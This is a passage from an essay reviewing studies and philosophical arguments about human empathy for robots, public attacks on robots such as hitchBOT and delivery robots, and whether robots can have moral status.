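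The result makes a large difference on this scale unlikely, but the scale may not measure how seriously people take each wrong. Someone can call shooting a colleague and shooting an expensive robot both unacceptable while thinking the first far worse. Each participant saw only one of the victims, so nobody had to compare them. The human version may also have been less convincing. The actor moved stiffly to imitate a machine, and the gunshots lacked some of the smoke and impact effects that the company had added for the robot. Of the 34 people who called their videos unrealistic, 23 had watched the human. If viewers suspected that the actor was in no danger, they may have judged his treatment more leniently than they would judge real abuse.

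The participants did distinguish between the human and robot victims once they fought back. They rated the human's fighting back 3.74, close to "discretionary", and the robot's 2.99 (p = 0.003), mainly because they saw the robot's blows as more abusive. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve protection but have no right to defend themselves. They compare this to Kahn's interviews about Robovie, in which children objected to harming the robot but not to owning it. Fear could also explain the difference, since films have made robots that attack people a familiar threat.

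### Which robots make people angry

In an experiment reported in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 201 people each watched about 35 seconds of abuse of one of three robots. Average self-reported anger was 3.04 for a six-legged spider robot, 4.19 for a two-legged robot and 4.12 for a humanoid. Viewers also found the spider the least human. The researchers conclude that human-like features make people more protective.

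But the abuse differed between videos. Someone broke off the spider's legs one at a time, whereas people laughed as they kicked and shoved the other two robots. The spider suffered the worst damage but its video caused the least anger, which suggests that viewers were not reacting to damage alone. They may have been reacting to the mockery rather than to the robots' shape. Some viewers of the spider video assumed that it showed a test of whether the robot could adapt, while viewers of the humanoid video wrote about bullying. The experiment can't separate the effect of mockery from that of shape because it had no video of people mocking the spider or calmly dismantling the humanoid.

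Software also detected brief expressions of anger on the participants' faces through their webcams, averaging 0.42 per person for the two-legged robot, 0.06 for the humanoid and 0.01 for the spider. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that the two-legged robot, which viewers found the eeriest, provoked the strongest response. But there were so few angry expressions that a handful of expressive people could have accounted for the difference, and participants reported about as much anger over the humanoid as over the two-legged robot.

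A second paper, *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), almost certainly reports on the same people as the first, since both have 201 participants with the same average age, the same numbers of men and women and the same average anger. The researchers also divided the participants by moral outlook, according to whether they gave more weight to care and fairness or to loyalty, authority and purity. The type of robot affected anger in much the same way in both groups. Among the more traditional participants who saw the two-legged robot or the humanoid, about 40 per cent supported some legal protection for robots, an idea most people in Geneva had called ridiculous.

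### Robots in the street

All these viewers were watching someone else's behaviour on a screen. People who meet a robot in public can help it, ignore it or kick it, and their recorded behaviour has been much less kind. The hitchhiking robot hitchBOT, built by David Harris Smith and Frauke Zeller, had travelled across Canada and Europe by relying on strangers for lifts. In August 2015, near the start of a journey across the United States, someone destroyed it in Philadelphia. Küster and colleagues quote Darling as being a little surprised that it took so long for something bad to happen to the robot, and more surprised by the sympathy that followed. Thousands of people expressed support, and some apologised to hitchBOT on Twitter. Darling told Wired, in remarks that MIT News reproduces, that she thought robot ethics was "about humans" rather than robots.

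Children can be rough with robots too. When researchers put Robovie in shopping malls and other public places, people blocked its way and kicked it, and children did this often enough that engineers worked on ways for the robot to escape. The children in Kahn's study were more sympathetic, but they had just played with Robovie while an adult watched, whereas children in a mall did not know the robot and were often with friends. The two groups were also made up of different children, so the findings do not show that a child who sympathises with a robot will go on to kick it.

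Soldiers' attachment to bomb-disposal robots is the opposite case, because soldiers work with these machines for long periods and may owe their lives to them. They can care about a robot that has no face and does not whimper. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, however, and stories of soldiers who took risks to save a robot do not show how many others treated theirs as equipment. Gratitude and habit could also explain the attachment without any empathy, since people grow fond of ships and tools too.

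Reports of abuse have become more common as companies put delivery robots on pavements. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd that surrounded and pounded a delivery robot in Los Angeles and a man in Miami who tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement and posted the video with the caption "Protecting the world from AI". A clip of internet celebrities kicking and mocking a humanoid robot, which appeared on YouTube in January 2025, had more than 18 million views within a few months.

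*Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia* (Byrne, 2026) describes the city as a place where robots get "kicked, graffitied, and decapitated", and covers an artist's attempt to build a friendlier one. But some resistance there is nonviolent. In October 2026, police arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for standing in front of a delivery robot. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports that she had made a habit of blocking the robots and intended to do it again.

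### How sympathy and abuse coexist

Part of the explanation is that a robot that meets many people can be attacked often even if very few of them are violent. If a delivery robot passes a thousand people a day and one of them kicks it, it gets kicked every day, although 99.9 per cent of them leave it alone. It took very few people to destroy hitchBOT, even though thousands could mourn it. News reports and viral videos don't show what proportion of people attack robots, because nobody films the people who walk past.

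The people who kick robots may also differ from those who protest. Compassionate people hesitated longer before striking a Hexbug, and *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) links verbal abuse of robots to antisocial tendencies in general. The same paper describes a 2007 video in which staff of the technology site DVICE hit and strangled a Pleo until it broke, and interprets their laughter as a lack of empathy. But laughter is not a reliable sign of this, because people also giggle when they are uneasy, as Bartneck and Hu's students may have done.

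People's motives for attacking robots also matter. *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (Sparrow, 2023) discusses a woman who kicked a robot dog in the head on a night out in Brisbane, and calls the impulse "quintessentially human" because technology so often frustrates people. The men in Sacramento presented their attack as a stand against AI, perhaps mostly as a joke. According to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, an intruder fleeing a healthcare centre deliberately drove over a security robot, presumably to get away. None of these acts implies indifference to robots in general. Someone who would feel sorry for Spot may still resent a machine that blocks the pavement and belongs to a company they dislike.

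The same person can feel both discomfort and compassion toward a robot. Küster's participants felt more discomfort after watching Spot or Atlas than after watching a Roomba, even though they thought the harmed Atlas deserved compassion. Many people also seem to feel fairly weak sympathy for robots, judging by the lukewarm ratings in that study, so anger, alcohol or an audience of friends could easily outweigh it.

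A person who abuses a robot may still see it as more than an object. The media equation predicts that people will treat machines socially, which can include cruelty, since people are often cruel to each other. In Los Angeles, Jag Gonzalez, 28, set a fallen delivery robot back on its wheels and, three hours later, found a man kicking the same robot. Gonzalez tried to stop him. The man crouched, looked into the robot's LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again.

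## Whether empathy for robots is a mistake or a moral guide

If empathy is a sign that robots can suffer, people have a direct reason to protect them. Even if robots feel nothing, someone who feels sorry for a kicked delivery robot may be right to worry about the man kicking it. Enjoying hurting a lifelike machine may reveal something about his character, and doing it often might change him.

### Empathy as evidence that a robot feels

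The main reason to distrust empathy is the debunking argument that an intuition is poor evidence if its causes have nothing to do with whether it is true. Cues such as eyes, whimpers and stories trigger empathy, and a machine can have them without feeling anything, as a Pleo does when its tilt sensor makes it whimper. A person's empathy for a robot is therefore poor evidence that the robot feels.

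Some invented numbers show how poor a guide empathy is to whether a robot can feel. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 lifelike robots can feel, and that people feel concern for 90 per cent of the robots that can feel and 80 per cent of those that cannot. They will then feel concern for 90 feeling robots and 720 unfeeling ones. Only 90 of these 810 robots can feel, so learning that a robot arouses concern raises the chance that it can feel from 10 per cent to only about 11 per cent. If people felt concern for only 10 per cent of the unfeeling robots, there would be 90 of each kind, and the chance would rise to 50 per cent. Empathy is informative only if unfeeling things rarely arouse it, and toy makers try to build toys that arouse it.

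The argument is weaker against empathy for animals, because a dog's whimper normally comes from pain and nobody designed it to please customers. But people still misread animals. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) point out in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* that people find the laboured breathing of flat-faced dogs cute, although it is a problem breeders caused by selecting for looks.

People could also fail to notice a machine that does feel. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine an AI system with the hopes and fears of an adult human, housed in a bland box that communicates only through text. It wants to live, but it can only display a warning that deleting the program will cancel its tasks, with a choice of yes or no. They hope few people would kill a pleading child for a $10,000 pay rise, but many might press "yes" for less, even after learning that the box was a person. For machines like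 this one, the 90 per cent figure would be far too high, and people's lack of concern would not be evidence that the machines feel nothing.

However, the debunking argument works only against people who conclude from their empathy that the robot feels, and few adults seem to do this. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, cites research by Sherry Turkle and colleagues in which most people, when asked, knew that the robot dog Aibo and the robot seal Paro lacked the emotions they had projected onto the robots. The fault may therefore lie in the emotion rather than in anyone's considered judgement, just as a person can feel dizzy on a glass floor while being sure that it will hold.

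The stabbing had a small effect on people's ratings of George, so emotion and judgement are not completely separate. But the viewers who sympathised with Atlas apparently never based their objections on a belief that it felt anything, so proving that it felt nothing would not remove their reason for objecting.

### Behaviour as sufficient evidence

*Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* presents Danaher's full case for judging robots by their behaviour, a view he calls ethical behaviourism. He accepts that sentience may be what ultimately matters, but argues that anyone who accepts a dog's behaviour as evidence of sentience and rejects the same behaviour in a robot has to explain the difference.

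Danaher asks readers to imagine learning that their spouse of twenty years, who is as loving as ever, is an alien with a silicon-based body. He thinks it would be remarkably cruel to decide that the spouse no longer mattered because of what they were made of.

Danaher wants people to check whether a robot behaves consistently, because he does not think a single whimper is enough. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg and you see him jumping up and down the next day, you have reason to think he was faking. Similarly, a Pleo that cried when someone hung it by the tail, but never learned to avoid that person, would presumably fail the test. In the numerical example, a test like this would lower the 80 per cent figure, because it is harder to build an unfeeling machine that behaves like an injured animal in every situation than one that whimpers. Danaher also thinks it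 is worse to exclude a being that deserves concern than to include one that doesn't. He therefore takes seriously a threshold as low as the behaviour of a chicken or a mouse, which robots might soon reach.

Smids's main objection is that behaviour supports a belief in pain only when pain is the best explanation for it. When someone hits a dog and it screams, shrinks away and later avoids its attacker, pain explains this well. If a robot dog does the same, the better explanation is that engineers designed it to act that way. Dogs also have nervous systems and share ancestors with humans, which makes it more likely that their pain resembles ours.

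Danaher had already answered a similar objection: genetically engineered children would matter as much as any others, so having a designer cannot rule out moral status. Smids agrees, and claims only that knowing how a particular robot works can remove the reason for thinking that it feels. This seems right, and Danaher's own definition of behaviour makes it hard for him to reject. He counts brain activity as behaviour because scientists can observe it, and engineers can also observe a robot's circuits and code, such as the tilt sensor in a Pleo and the program that responds to it.

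Danaher and Smids also disagree about whether anyone can apply the test without first deciding what gives a being moral status. In *What matters for moral status*, an exchange with the philosopher Shevlin, Danaher maintains that it does not matter much which mental property gives a being that status. Smids argues that people need to know this to choose which behaviour to look at. For example, a robot that reasoned brilliantly but never showed distress might pass if moral status depends on intelligence, but fail if it depends on the capacity for pain.

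### Moral status as a relationship

In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, the philosophers Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) reject the search for a hidden property that gives a being moral status. Most ethical theories choose such a property first and then check who has it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think people do the reverse, responding to something as someone or as a mere thing and afterwards finding properties that justify the response. On this view, moral status comes from how people relate to a thing and the part it plays in their lives. Danaher reports that their earlier work on animals emphasised names and homes. People who name an animal and take it into the house have already begun to treat it as someone who matters.

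If they are right, the names and paper hats at the Lift workshop did not distort anyone's judgement of the Pleos, because naming and dressing things is one way they come to matter. The debunking argument would then lose its force, because it assumes a fact about the robot that empathy can get right or wrong. Coeckelbergh draws on the approach in *Why Care About Robots?* (2018) to recommend less certainty and more patience in judging the moral standing of robots.

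Critics object that this makes moral status depend on whatever a society happens to accept. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that no individual can change a community's shared standards at will, because they are social facts that its members have to work out together and keep renewing. This shows that moral status could be stable, but not that a community could be wrong about it. Slaveholding societies also had stable standards, and these excluded enslaved people. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to condemn such exclusion, but the most obvious grounds are that enslaved people suffered and were the equals of their owners, whatever anyone thought of them. *Robot Rights?* (2020) argues that listing robots alongside slaves and women dehumanises those people.

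Another critic, Henrik Skaug Sætra, argues that the relational view still depends on properties, since how people relate to something depends on what it is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that properties do matter, but only as they appear to people within a relationship. The bland box is a serious problem for this answer. It would appear to its users to be an ordinary program, so nobody would relate to it as a person, yet deleting it would surely wrong it.

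### Making machines that look like what they are

Schwitzgebel and Sebo want to change the machines so that empathy becomes a better guide. Under their emotional alignment policy, designers should make artificial entities that elicit emotional reactions appropriate to the entities' capacities and moral status. Designers should not give an unfeeling tool a face that makes people pity it, or make a sentient system look like a bland box. In the earlier example, this would reduce concern for unfeeling robots while keeping it high for any that can feel.

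A label stating that a system is not sentient would not be enough to satisfy the policy. Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe an unfeeling system that has such a label but also an expressive face and voice. A user might believe the label and still respond to the face, much as people in Geneva felt for a robot dinosaur they called an unfeeling machine. But the policy allows make-believe, so people may cry over a character in a game as long as their ordinary attitudes return when they stop playing. A toy like the Pleo therefore need not violate it.

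*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the policy assumes someone can assess a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo answer that designs should reflect the uncertainty, for example by giving more expressive faces and voices to systems that are more likely to matter morally. Designers would then need only rough probabilities, but experts disagree even about those, and manufacturers have a financial interest in the result. A company selling companions profits when customers care too much about them, while a company selling assistants might prefer customers to care too little. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a company that makes its miserable, overworked systems express satisfaction with a 168-hour week.

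### Whether cruelty to robots spreads

Darling is concerned mainly with people. She draws on Immanuel Kant, who thought that animals had no moral status because they were not rational, but that cruelty to them was wrong because it made people callous towards one another. Darling writes that she would step in if her child kicked a robotic dog in the park, even if property damage were not an issue, because she would not want the child to learn that kicking living things was acceptable. She is less sure about adults. When she told Charlie Brooker, the creator of the television series *Black Mirror*, that nobody knew whether attacking lifelike robots was a healthy outlet, he suggested that it might instead train "people's cruelty muscles".

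If such attacks did make people more violent, Darling thinks governments might restrict them with rules like those against animal abuse. Most people at the Lift workshop had dismissed legal protection for robots, but such a law would protect people without implying that robots have interests.

Darling admits that the evidence is lacking. Many American states require social workers, vets and doctors to report animal abuse because it often occurs in the same homes as child abuse. But violent people may hurt both animals and children without either habit causing the other, and research on whether children who abuse animals become more violent is mixed. Evidence about video games is also inconclusive. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, describes researchers as divided between those who find it obvious that violent media increase aggression and those who see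 little or no evidence of it.

Evidence about robots is even more limited. The Hexbug study and Bartneck and Hu's hammer experiment measured how people treated a robot, but not how they treated others afterwards. The reported link between verbal abuse of robots and antisocial tendencies could mean only that antisocial people are more likely to abuse robots. In 2025, Schwitzgebel and Sebo still called Darling's suggestion an empirical question that needed further research.

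In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people to smash either a lifelike robot or a dull object of equal value, then observe how they treated a stranger. This would measure only a short-term effect, whereas Kant and Darling worry about habits that form over years. Researchers could not reasonably ask children to abuse robots for that long. Darling suspects that research may never fully resolve the question.

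### What cruelty and kindness reveal

Sparrow tries to explain what is wrong with cruelty to robots without relying on its later effects. He uses virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that judges actions by the character they express. He describes a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black. The man is polite to the white one, but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people would call this racist without needing to know whether the man had ever mistreated a person. Similarly, he argues that only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot, so the pleasure is itself a vice.

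This argument depends heavily on motive. Neither an engineer who kicks Spot to test its balance nor a student who obeys an experimenter necessarily enjoys it. Even enjoyment can be ambiguous. In his article about the woman who kicked a robot dog in Brisbane, Sparrow himself accepts that people may enjoy representations of violence while rejecting real violence. The butler example is more convincing because the man's choice of victim reveals an attitude towards real people.

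Sparrow does not give similar credit for kindness to robots. He would see nothing admirable in patting a robot dog every day, taking it for walks and speaking to it gently. His first reason is that people condemn a bungled murder almost as much as a successful one, but give little praise to an attempt to help that could never have worked. His second is that virtue requires what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works, and a wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit from kindness.

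He allows some exceptions. A person who reasonably mistook a robot for a real dog could be kind to it, and someone who winces when a robot dog is kicked may be showing concern for real dogs. By this standard, the first protests in Geneva could reflect well on the participants, but years of devoted care for a Pleo would not. The Hexbug study offers some support for the second exception, because people with more empathic concern took longer to strike the robot.

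Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that vice requires knowledge too, because people cannot deliberately do wrong without understanding what they are doing. If a mistaken view of robots prevents virtue, it should also excuse vice. But this does not excuse someone who knows that a robot has no feelings and enjoys pretending that it suffers. Sparrow's criticism concerns what that person enjoys.

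Coeckelbergh's better reply is that people can practise kindness on a robot, just as pilots learn to fly in a simulator. They can know that the robot is a machine and still use the practice to become kinder to people. Whether this works is unknown. Engineers design flight simulators to respond as aircraft do, but a robot dog that never falls ill or bites might teach an undemanding kind of care. The proposal also assumes that habits carry over from robots to living things, so anyone who accepts it has reason to worry about cruelty to robots becoming a habit too.

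He also asks who gets to decide what a robot really is, since companies market robots as friends and people in power have often denied the needs of others. These are good reasons to examine claims about robots carefully, but they are not evidence that a Pleo benefits from being petted.

### Following the instinct with care

Darling advises people to accept their instinct to empathise and let reason guide how they act on it. She bases this partly on the study of animals, where researchers long dismissed anthropomorphism as sentimental. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the opposite mistake of refusing to see humanlike traits in animals, and argued that rejecting anthropomorphism outright holds back animal science. Darling also cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions are part of thinking and help people judge what is important.

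De Waal's argument applies less well to robots. Anthropomorphism can help a primatologist because apes have minds that resemble ours in some ways, whereas a Pleo has no feelings to discover. Nussbaum's point applies better, since an emotion can show people what they care about even when its object is only a toy.

Some critics say that empathy for robots is wasted because people need it for one another. Darling replies that empathy does not run out, and that parents love a second child as much as the first. She cites a 2019 study by Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino in which Americans who favoured government help with healthcare were over 80 per cent more likely to support animal rights. This suggests that people who care about one group often care about others, but it doesn't show that caring for robots takes nothing away from people. Money and time are still limited, and Schwitzgebel and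 Sebo give the example of a parent who feels inclined to buy luxury features for a chatbot with money that a child needs for emergency dental care.

Darling's view of soldiers shows what guiding the instinct might involve. She sees a soldier who risks death to save a robot as a person "whose first instinct is to be kind", but she still favours training that would discourage such attachment to robots.
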